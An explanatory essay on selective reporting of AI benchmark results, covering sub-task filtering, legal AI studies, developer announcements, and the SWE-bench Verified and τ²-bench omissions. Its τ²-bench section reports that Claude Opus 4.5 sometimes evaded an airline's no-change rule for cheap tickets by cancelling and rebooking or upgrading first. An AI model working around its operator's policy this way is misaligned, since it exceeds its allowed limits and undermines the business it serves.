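The choice of tasks also affects which product appears to be best. Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel averaged 79.5% on the four tasks it entered, according to Vals AI. The other averages in this table are simple means of the published task scores.

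| Product | Tasks entered and kept | Average on those tasks | Average on CoCounsel's four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel | 4 | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Harvey Assistant | 6 | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Oliver | 5 | 64.5% | 66.8% |
| Vincent AI | 5 | 63.8% | Not available |

CoCounsel has the highest average, based on the four tasks it entered, but Harvey Assistant did better on those same four. Harvey Assistant's overall average is lower because it also entered redlining (marking up changes to a contract), where it scored 65.0%. CoCounsel didn't enter that task. This composition effect doesn't require bad intent, because Vals AI wanted to test each product only on work it was designed for.

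Vals AI warns that the vendors' averages aren't comparable and says that CoCounsel comes second on its four tasks. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, however, reported that CoCounsel had the highest average across its four tasks. It also said that CoCounsel beat the lawyers on all four, but on chronologies CoCounsel scored 78.0% and the lawyers scored 80.2%.

A second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested legal research with 200 questions. Four products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Vendors could again withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in the first study chose not to be included. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal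 and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), vLex agreed to take part but then withdrew, and Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never joined.

In this study, the selection was among products, not sub-tasks. The 74% to 78% range covers only the vendors that stayed in, and it could be higher or lower than the range for the whole market. If vendors tend to withdraw when they do badly, the published results overstate how well legal AI performs in general. Nothing published about this study shows whether that happened.

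*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) summarises a recent argument that most legal benchmarks either release all their data, which may then end up in the training data of new models, or report their findings selectively. Vals AI's first study keeps most of its questions private but publishes a score for every product on every task that its vendor didn't withdraw from. Readers can recalculate the averages but can't check the individual answers.

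Vendors make a further selection when they advertise their results. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* says that CoCounsel outperformed other vendors in "core tasks like document summarization". CoCounsel came first on only one of the four tasks it entered, summarisation. After the second study, the vendor Alexi announced through Business Wire that its product had tied for the highest score on questions about a single jurisdiction. Both statements refer to a real result, but Harvey Assistant came first on CoCounsel's other three tasks, and Counsel Stack had the highest score on all three of the second study's criteria.

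## When leaving out sub-tasks is defensible

Researchers often leave out sub-tasks for reasons other than making a model look better. Doing so is most defensible early in model development. Before paying for a large training run, a lab usually compares training recipes, such as different mixes of text, on small, cheap models. These models score at chance on many hard sub-tasks, and a sub-task on which every model scores at chance can't be used to tell which recipe is better.

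### Chance-level sub-tasks and noise

Leaving out sub-tasks on which models only guess can help a lab tell which of two training recipes is better. Suppose a lab compares two recipes on 46 sub-tasks. Models trained with either recipe guess on 29 of them, and recipe A is 2 points better on each of the other 17. Luck typically moves each recipe's score on a sub-task by 3 points. Averaged over all 46 sub-tasks, A's true lead is 2 × 17/46, or 0.74 points, and luck typically moves the measured lead by 3 × √(2/46), or 0.63 points, so the lab will pick the better recipe about 88% of the time. On the 17 sub-tasks alone, the true lead is 2 points and luck typically moves the measured lead by 1.03, so the lab will pick correctly about 97% of the time. To reach 97% with all 46 sub-tasks, it would need about 2.7 times as many questions in each.

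Filtering also raises both recipes' average scores, but this does no harm if the lab only wants to know which recipe is better.

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters to test whether small models' results can predict those of larger ones. They started with 46 tasks from a public evaluation library and kept the 17 on which at least one of their models with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance, "to ensure we are measuring signal, not noise".

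They then fitted a curve that predicts a model's average error rate on the 17 tasks:

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the curve to the models trained with less compute, and ε is the error rate that very poor models approach. For three models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on a different collection of text, the predicted error rates were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true value. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending for a passage, they were off by 26% to 82%.

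Gadre and colleagues also checked whether their conclusion depended on the choice of tasks. With all 46 tasks included, the prediction was off by less than 3%. The error stayed below 10% for every cut-off less than 35 points above chance. The prediction became unreliable only at cut-offs of 40 points or more, which left few tasks.

Part of this stability follows from arithmetic. If 29 tasks stay at a constant error rate *c*, the average over all 46 is (17/46)(ε − k·e^(−γL)) + (29/46)*c*. This curve has the same shape as before, and any prediction error on the 17-task average shrinks to 17/46 of its size. Tasks that stay at chance are easy to predict, so the check supports the claim about averages but provides little evidence on whether small models' results are informative about the harder tasks.

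### Choosing which sub-tasks to keep

Gadre's filter removed MMLU, a multiple-choice suite with 57 subjects, but the Mosaic research team at Databricks, which maintains the same evaluation library, kept it. The team trained five models of 3 billion parameters on increasing amounts of text and checked whether scores on each of 39 benchmarks rose with the amount of training. It removed benchmarks on which scores moved erratically or fell with more training. It kept those on which all five models scored at chance level, including MMLU and some mathematics tests, because they measured abilities the team wanted to improve. The team accepted that these benchmarks would add noise to the aggregate score.

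Both decisions are reasonable. Gadre's study needed an average that changed smoothly enough to predict, while the Mosaic team wanted an aggregate score that could also show progress on hard problems once its models were good enough.

The Mosaic test is strict in that a useful benchmark can fail because two neighbouring models swapped places. A benchmark that gave random scores would put five models in the right order only once in 120 tries. The team chose the number of worked examples in some prompts by looking for the clearest trend. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, scores rose with training when the prompt had no examples and fell when it had one. Databricks warns that some real abilities may not improve steadily with scale, in which case its rule would remove valid tests.

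Filters of this kind are now common for languages other than English, where many tests are machine translations of uneven quality. In Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, describes how it cut 185 tasks in nine languages to 96, a set called FineTasks. It trained 49 small models and looked for four properties in each task:

- Scores rise as training goes on.
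- Scores vary little between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.
- The best model scores above chance, which the company calls "non-random performance".
- Models keep roughly the same ranking from one stage of training to the next.

Hugging Face describes the chance-level tasks it removed as useful but not ideal for early training. It also made exceptions, such as keeping a Telugu task that failed the criteria so that Telugu would have at least one task in which models write their own answers. Every Thai reasoning task was too noisy to keep, so a model's Thai score on FineTasks doesn't measure reasoning.

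Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025), in *FIN-bench-v2*, a Finnish suite, turned the non-random performance criterion into a formula:

NRC(T) = max(0, M_T − B_T)

M_T is the highest score that any model reached on task T at any point in training, and B_T is the task's chance level. The printed rule for keeping a task is NRC ≥ 0, which every task meets because NRC can't be negative. Even requiring NRC to be above zero would be lenient, since the best of many guessers usually beats chance. Gadre's 10-point margin is safer, but models that are only guessing can still pass it on short tasks. Gadre's study included 24 models with 154 million parameters. If 24 models guessed independently on 100 two-way questions, at least one would reach 60% about half the time.

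A different criterion in FIN-bench-v2 does most of the work of excluding chance-level tasks. It requires

(S − B) / σ > 3

To meet the non-random criterion used by Kytöniemi and colleagues, the median of a model's last five scores on a task must be more than three standard deviations of those scores above chance. They calculate this margin for five wordings of the prompt and use the median result. One task, on judging whether events are causally related, passed this criterion but failed the other three.

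The final suite has 12 tasks. The ten that Kytöniemi's team names as excluded include a set of school mathematics problems, an arithmetic task and MMLU. The suite was meant to cover mathematics, but none is left. This matters little for the models of about 2 billion parameters that the team used to choose the tasks, since they couldn't do the mathematics. But the team then used the suite to compare four much larger models, which might have differed in mathematical ability, so a filter that suited the small models may have been wrong for the larger ones.

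### What filtering gains

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much filtering improves decisions. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies over the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of its training run, divided by that model's average. Using models trained on 25 different collections of text, they tested whether the ratio of signal to noise predicts "decision accuracy", which is how often small models rank a pair of collections in the same order as larger models do. The ratio and decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.79.

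Heineman's team then ranked the sub-tasks within a suite by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the best. With only 16 of MMLU's sub-tasks, decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher than with all of them. On AutoBencher, a suite of machine-written questions, using six sub-tasks gave a gain of 5 points. These gains are modest and may be partly luck, because the team chose 16 and 6 after plotting results for subsets of many sizes.

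Changing the metric can help more than dropping sub-tasks. Instead of marking each answer right or wrong, Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A small model that never solves a mathematics problem may still give the correct answer a higher probability than a worse model does. Decision accuracy rose from 46.0%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 76.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 68.3% to 95.3% on MBPP, a programming test. It improved on 90% of the 30 benchmarks.

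On SQuAD, a reading test, using this metric raised the error in predicting a larger model's score from 7.6% to 27.8%. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which users of commercial models often lack. But developers can see their own models' probabilities, so a chance-level score is not always a good reason for them to drop a sub-task.

### What a filtered average hides

Selecting sub-tasks by small models' scores removes those on which small models guess and larger ones suddenly improve. The average score on the remaining sub-tasks then rises more smoothly with model size than the models' abilities do.

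*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plots models' scores on each of Gadre's 46 tasks against the models' loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or got worse as loss fell.

Beating chance also doesn't reliably show which tasks have a clean trend. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is one of the 17 tasks that passed Gadre's filter, but scores on it rose and fell as models improved. At most 16 of Lourie's 18 clean tasks therefore passed the filter, so it must have removed at least two.

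The 39% applies to one collection of tasks and one way of running them. Lourie and colleagues found that CommonsenseQA did have a clean trend in another team's experiments, which used different prompts and more answer choices. Poorly chosen training settings can also hide a trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of settings they tried per model size, using models with as few as 4 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations, they saw no reliable relationship between size and loss, but with 256 they could estimate it accurately. That study measured loss, not task scores, so it doesn't show that the 28 irregular tasks would become regular with better training.

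Leaving out sub-tasks is hardest to defend when the claim is about progress in general. Gadre's team claimed only that average error is predictable, and said single tasks were much harder to predict. Someone who used the same 17 tasks to argue that AI abilities grow smoothly would be relying on a selection that favours that conclusion.

### Saving money

Running a model on a full suite can be expensive, especially when the model works as an agent and each task takes many steps. A random sample of questions costs less.

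Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, studied how far scores on a sample differ from scores on the full benchmark. Most random samples are close, but a few are far off, because models tend to find the same questions hard. A sample with too many easy questions raises every model's score together. The typical size of this shared error is

s = √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))) × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

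N is the number of questions in the benchmark, k is the number sampled and M is the number of models. σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores on single questions, and ρ is the average correlation between models' scores. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 models on 100 of 1,000 questions, and σ is 0.45, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%. If ρ is 0.4, the shared error is typically 2.8 points. Testing 1,000 models would reduce it only to 2.7 points, because they would all answer the same sample of questions, which may be unusually easy or hard. The shared error affects the ranking less than the scores because it moves all the models in the same direction.

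Ling's team proposes BestRand, a method for avoiding the worst samples. An evaluator runs a few "probe" models on a pool of questions, draws many random subsets from the pool, and keeps the subset on which the probe models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. Other models then answer only the questions in that subset. The table gives the average error in percentage points on 44 text benchmarks and 10 agent benchmarks.

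| Share of questions kept | Text, random | Text, BestRand | Agents, random | Agents, BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

BestRand uses models' results to choose a subset of questions whose average score matches the full set's. The same search would be cherry-picking if a developer instead kept the subset on which its own model scored highest. In the example with 1,000 questions, the model's score on the best of 1,000 random subsets would be about 14 points above its score on the full set.

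### Removing faulty questions

Faulty answer keys are another reason to leave out questions. According to Lourie and colleagues, an early version of the evaluation library that Gadre's team used had incorrect answers for SIQA, a test of social reasoning. Gadre's team ran at least some of its experiments with that version. SIQA isn't among the 17 tasks the team kept, possibly because of the wrong answers. If so, the filter hid the error, just as dropping low scores would have hidden the mis-scoring of Ovcharov's Czech answers.

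Low scores and noise are weak evidence that questions are faulty. Heineman's team looked at 20 MMLU sub-tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions. Ten of these were also among the 20 sub-tasks with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. But if errors and noise were unrelated, about seven sub-tasks would still overlap by chance, and ten or more would overlap 7.5% of the time.

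A fair check for faulty questions covers those the model got right as well as those it got wrong, and any correction applies to every model in the comparison. Suppose a model's answers match the key on 70 of 100 questions, and ten questions are faulty, including five of those 70. Removing all ten gives a score of 65 out of 90, or 72.2%. If the developer checks only the questions its model got wrong, it will find and remove only the other five faulty ones, and the score will be 70 out of 95, or 73.7%.

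### Choosing sub-tasks that separate models

In some specialised fields, even the best models are close to chance on many sub-tasks. *fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) introduces 23 tasks for a brain-imaging technique that measures blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. Models have to work out from the signal what a person was doing, such as tapping the left or right hand. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo tested ten models and gave each task an "informativeness" score, which combines how stable the models' ranking is, how far the best three models are above chance, and how widely scores are spread compared with the noise.

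They offer two optional subsets based on this score. HighInfo has the 16 most informative tasks, and the other subset has 20 tasks, including at least one from every type of activity. They publish results for all 23 tasks and recommend the full suite for broader evaluation. Readers can use the full results to calculate how HighInfo changes the averages for models trained on some people and tested on others.

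| | All 23 tasks | HighInfo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| fNIRSNet23 (best model) | 57.8% | 65.3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis (a simple classical method) | 56.8% | 64.1% |
| Chance level | 42.0% | 44.8% |

On the HighInfo subset, fNIRSNet23's lead over the classical method hardly changes, from 1.0 to 1.2 points, but its average score rises by 7.5 points. About 2.8 points of that rise come from a higher chance level, because the subset has a larger share of two-way tasks. HighInfo is therefore suitable for comparing these two models but misleading as a measure of how well either can read brain signals. It leaves out both of the suite's emotion tasks, on which all ten models scored close to chance.

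Mäkelä and Ruotsalo chose the HighInfo tasks using the same ten models they were comparing, so those models' HighInfo averages may be slightly inflated by luck. This doesn't affect models tested later, because the subset is already fixed, but HighInfo could still undervalue a new model that was much better at recognising emotions.

### Keeping the tasks that models fail

Benchmark designers sometimes do the opposite and keep the tasks on which current models do badly, so that the benchmark stays difficult for longer. For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) filtered a larger pool to select 160 accounting tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored low.

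Filtering out tasks that certain models solve lowers those models' scores more than other models' scores. As an extreme example, suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, including 45 that both solve. If the designer keeps only the 40 tasks that the first model failed, it scores 0% and the second scores 37.5%. Filtering on several models, as the accounting benchmark does, spreads the disadvantage among them but doesn't remove it. Running the models again would correct for any bad luck during the filtering, but the remaining tasks would still be ones that those models find unusually hard.

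Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have lowered the scores of the three models used for filtering and of others from the same families. They argue that it didn't determine the ranking, because newer models from two of the families did well. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol came third with 51.5%. These results show that a family can rank highly despite the filter, but the filter could still have affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the filtering models, scored 48.0%, 4.6 points behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which the designers hadn't used for filtering. The filter could account for some or all of that gap.

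The absolute scores need even more caution. Claude Fable 5 scored 56.4% on tasks that the designers chose for their difficulty, so it would probably do better on a typical month's bookkeeping. The 160 tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from measuring how much selecting hard tasks lowered each score.

### What separates a sound filter from cherry-picking

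Whether leaving out sub-tasks is defensible depends mainly on whose scores decide which ones stay. If the choice is based on the reported model's own scores, its average will be too high. Using another model's scores removes the winner's curse, but the composition effect can remain if the two models have similar weaknesses. If the developer of the mixed model from the earlier examples kept only the sub-tasks on which an older version with the same weaknesses beat chance, the new model's average would still be about 4 points too high. It is safer to use a rule that depends only on the questions and the answer key, such as leaving out any sub-task in which every correct answer is the same.

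An author who has seen the results can adjust the rule for leaving out sub-tasks until the average looks good. A dated list from before the run prevents this. Authors who set the rule later can report results under other rules, as Gadre's team did by varying the cut-off and including all 46 tasks.

The filter also has to suit the claim. The defence that works for comparing training recipes doesn't work for a product announcement, because customers want to know what the model can and can't do. A filter can also become outdated, so developers need to review it as their models improve. A sub-task that was useless for comparing models of 2 billion parameters may be the best test of a model 30 times larger.

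Publishing the scores on every sub-task, including those left out, lets readers judge the filter. Gadre's team released its results for all 46 tasks, so Lourie's team could examine the ones the filter had removed.

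## What audits of AI developers' published results show

AI developers mostly present their benchmark results in the blog post or press release that announces a model. They can leave out a whole benchmark or only part of one, and leaving out part changes what the published score means. Researchers have studied the omission of whole benchmarks across many announcements, but the evidence on partial omission comes mainly from single cases that developers disclosed themselves.

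### Which benchmarks the announcements of 2025 included

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They read each model's main announcement and recorded the benchmarks by hand. They counted a benchmark only if the announcement named it and gave a score in a main table or figure, according to their dataset page, *Benchmarking-Cultures-25*. At least one such benchmark appeared in 112 of the releases, which together featured 231 different benchmarks.

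| Number of times | Benchmarks used by that many developers | Benchmarks used in that many releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| 6 or more | 7.3% | 21.2% |

Only one developer used each of 146 benchmarks. Of these, 89 appeared in a single release, and the developer used the other 57 again.

Models are hard to compare because developers often report different benchmarks. The most common benchmark, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed. If two developers chose their benchmarks independently, both would include it only about 22% of the time. The fifteenth most common benchmark appeared in 16.0% of announcements, so both would include it less than 3% of the time.

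Much of this fragmentation could have ordinary causes. The dataset includes tests of speech translation and image editing, which a text-only model can't take. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, the latest in December, so other developers had little time to adopt them. Developers had created or helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models. Rivals may be reluctant to use these 36, which could account for at most a quarter of the 146.

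A developer that ran 50 benchmarks and published its ten best scores would look the same in this dataset as one that ran only ten, because the dataset contains only published results. Baack and colleagues think the announcements are unlikely to reflect all of a developer's internal testing. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues go further and cite the study as support for the claim that developers leave weaker results undisclosed. That claim is plausible, but the dataset can't show whether any undisclosed results were weaker.

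The audit by Baack and colleagues can't reveal missing sub-tasks, because they usually recorded variants of a benchmark under one name. A developer that reported half of a suite could look the same as one that reported all of it.

The evidence on how developers describe benchmarks is stronger. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers evidently describe the same test differently to suit different messages, which makes it more plausible that they also choose tests to suit a message.

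In 2024, Chan noticed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's earlier announcement of Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four but gave no scores for them, so this explanation for the omission is a guess.

Chan had firmer evidence about a different choice in the same announcement. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a 57-subject test suite. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, while the models in the comparison had not. It scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the others. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's method in the caption but didn't make clear that the other models had used a different one.

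### Do models look better on the benchmarks developers report?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests for selective reporting using scores on benchmarks that developers didn't report. Most of its authors work at Epoch AI, a research group that runs some benchmarks itself and collects results on others. Google DeepMind funded the study, employs two of its five authors, and is one of the eight developers whose reporting was examined.

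They began with a formula that puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to many scores produces an ability estimate for each model, even when the models were tested on different benchmarks.

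The test for selective reporting compares two such estimates for each model:

1. Call a benchmark "reported" if at least one of the eight developers has ever published a score on it.
2. Keep only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared them with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models.
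3. Estimate each model's ability once from the reported group and once from the unreported group. One benchmark has to be in both groups to put the two estimates on the same scale, so they repeated the process with different benchmarks in that role.
4. Average the differences between the two estimates.

Estimates from the benchmarks that developers reported were higher by 0.12 units on average, as expected if developers publish mainly the results on which their models do well. The best models of the day were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equalled two to three months of progress.

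To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each shared benchmark. The random splits often produced gaps as large as the real one, with p-values ranging from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaging 0.22. The researchers therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers tune models for particular benchmarks or report scores strategically.

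With 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a real effect. If gaps between random groups roughly follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap had to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. A test of this size would detect a true gap of 0.12 only about one time in five. A gap of 0.12 is not negligible, since the study's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 differ by only 0.14. The result does make a very large gap, such as a year of progress, unlikely.

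The test would also miss the most obvious kind of selection, the omission that made Chan suspicious, because of how it defines "reported". If Anthropic publishes a score on a benchmark and OpenAI leaves it out, the benchmark still counts as reported for OpenAI's models. A more direct test would compare each model's results on the benchmarks its developer published with its results on those the developer left out.

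Models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Each developer could therefore make its models look better by choosing which benchmarks to report, though these results don't show that either did.

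Even a significant gap would have had several possible explanations. Developers may train their models for the benchmarks they plan to report, or work harder on coding than on the skills that the unreported benchmarks measure. Ho and colleagues also used overall benchmark scores, so their result can't show whether developers omitted sub-tasks.

### The missing problems in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes a set of tests. Developers normally report results for the benchmark as a whole, so selective reporting would mean leaving out individual problems instead of sub-tasks, but this would affect the average in the same way.

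OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives the model's score as 54.6%. Further down the page, OpenAI explains that this score omits 23 problems "whose solutions could not run on our infrastructure", and that counting them all as failures would lower it to 52.1%. A footnote lists the 23 problems by name.

GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% means it solved about 260 of the 477 remaining problems. Its score on all 500 would have been 52% if it had failed the 23 omitted problems and 56.7% if it had solved them, so the omission could have raised or lowered the result. OpenAI doesn't mention the omission where it first reports the 54.6%, but its disclosure is otherwise unusually complete. It explains why the problems were left out, lists them and gives the worst-case score.

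The stated reason is credible because Epoch AI, an evaluator with no model to sell, has had the same trouble. It excludes 16 problems from its own runs, for example because their tests need network access. Its *SWE-bench Verified* describes such exclusions as fairly common among developers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also used 477 problems for GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but fixed the problems and ran all 500 for later models.

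The table shows how far a published score of 80% could be from the score on all 500 problems.

| Evaluation | Problems run | Largest possible fall (points) | Largest possible rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 | 477 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI's own runs | 484 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic: later models | 500 | 0 | 0 |

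Restoring the missing problems could lower a high-scoring model's score by more than it could raise it, because the model can't do much better on them than it does on the rest. The largest possible changes are unlikely, but a point or two could matter when leading models' scores are close. Anyone with a model's results on all 500 problems can use OpenAI's list to check whether the missing 23 are unusually hard.

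Nothing suggests that OpenAI omitted the 23 problems because GPT-4.1 failed them. A problem that won't run produces no valid score to select on, and the footnote also applies to OpenAI's older models in the same table. OpenAI left them out for a technical reason, similar to skipping a sub-task that is too expensive to run.

In February 2026 OpenAI dropped the whole SWE-bench Verified benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. OpenAI says at least six engineers reviewed each problem. The company pointed to tests that were too narrow or too broad, and recommended using SWE-bench Pro until better evaluations exist.

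Dropping a benchmark for bad questions is reasonable, and OpenAI gave its reasons publicly. But it audited only problems that o3 had failed, so the audit can't show how many of the other 362 problems are faulty. Correcting scores based on this audit would also have favoured o3, which OpenAI avoided by dropping the benchmark.

Developers don't always stop reporting a benchmark once its errors are known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's appearances in 2025 announcements came after that estimate.

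### The missing airline score in τ²-bench

A clearer case of an omitted sub-task comes from τ²-bench, the company Sierra's test of AI customer-service agents. In its three sub-tasks, the agent handles orders and returns (Retail), handles bookings (Airline), and helps customers with technical faults (Telecom).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The card's main results table gives scores for one benchmark's Retail and Telecom sub-tasks but leaves the Airline score to a footnote. A later section explains that Anthropic found faults in the Airline sub-task's set-up and grading, made a corrected version, and sent the corrections to the benchmark's authors.

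One of the faults concerned customers with the cheapest tickets, which the airline's policy says they can't change. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes got around this rule by cancelling the booking and making a new one, or by first upgrading to a more expensive ticket, which the policy allowed customers to change. The grading counted only a refusal as correct, so it marked these attempts as failures.

Anthropic treats this as a grading problem but also says the behaviour conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. An airline might well agree with the original grading, since it wouldn't want its customer-service agent to help passengers avoid its rules. So a buyer may learn something useful from a low score on the original version.

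Anthropic doesn't publish an average over the sub-tasks, but its scores show what leaving out Airline would do to one.

| Model | Retail and Telecom only | All three, original Airline | All three, corrected Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.6% | 85.7% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.1% | 84.7% | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79.2% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, dropping the original Airline sub-task raises the average by 7.8 points. Almost all of this is a composition effect, because its original Airline score was 70.1%, far below the other two. (The footnote in the same document gives 67.9% instead, which would make the rise 8.5 points.)

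Leaving out Airline barely helps Claude Opus 4.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 leads by 1.5 points without Airline and by 1.0 with the original version included. Correcting Airline has a larger effect. It raises Claude Opus 4.5's score on the sub-task by 17.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by only 7.4, which widens the lead to 4.4 points. Anthropic applied the same corrections to all three of its models, but it reports scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Retail and Telecom and not on Airline, so readers can't tell how the corrected sub-task would affect the comparison with Google.

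This is visible only because Anthropic disclosed both versions. A reader who skips the footnotes sees the two higher scores in the main table.

News coverage can also treat one sub-task as representative of a whole benchmark. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* used the model's Telecom score of 98.7%, up from 95.6%, to illustrate its skill with tools. Telecom is the least informative of the benchmark's three sub-tasks for comparing leading models. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had already scored between 98.0% and 98.2% on it, while the original Airline scores leave far more room for improvement. The article's focus on Telecom isn't evidence that OpenAI withheld the other scores.

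### Omissions that nobody disclosed

The omissions in SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench are known because OpenAI and Anthropic described them. These cases show how developers behave when they disclose an omission, but provide little evidence of how often developers leave something out without disclosing it.

Independent runs can catch some undisclosed omissions. If a developer published an average over its best sub-tasks under the name of the full suite, an outsider who ran every sub-task would probably get a lower score. Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, match those of independent runs. This suggests that those scores are accurate, but one short, widely used test gives developers few opportunities to leave anything out.

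Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which outside researchers measured a Gemini model at 65.2% on MMLU, compared with 71.8% in Google's report. They don't establish the cause of the gap, and a different prompt or model version could explain it as well as missing subjects.

Small omissions are harder to detect on agent benchmarks because the software around the model strongly affects scores. Epoch AI found that changing only this software made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. Counting OpenAI's 23 missing problems as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score by 2.5 points. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the omission, an outsider who got a score 2.5 points lower would have had little reason to suspect it.

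## What reporting norms require

Readers can rarely detect a small omission, so they depend on what authors and developers disclose. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) draw on three years of maintaining a widely used library for testing language models. They describe pressure to "cherry-pick favorable tasks" and argue that without standard reporting requirements, it is easy to publish accurate but misleading numbers.

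Most of the existing checklists, standards and official guidance are voluntary, and many are written for people other than the developer who announces a score. None of those described below requires a developer to list the sub-tasks it ran but did not report.

### Rules for research papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper and rejects papers without one. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. A "no" isn't in itself a reason for rejection, so authors don't have to follow the practices on the checklist.

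Several questions on the checklist relate to selective reporting. Authors state whether the claims in their abstract match the scope of their results, and whether they report error bars or similar information. The guidance on limitations mentions methods tested on only a few datasets. The item closest to unreported results covers computing power. Authors should disclose whether the project used more than the published experiments did, for example on failed experiments they left out. An author who ran 162 sub-tasks and reported 130 could satisfy this item without naming the other 32. The checklist has no question about chance levels.

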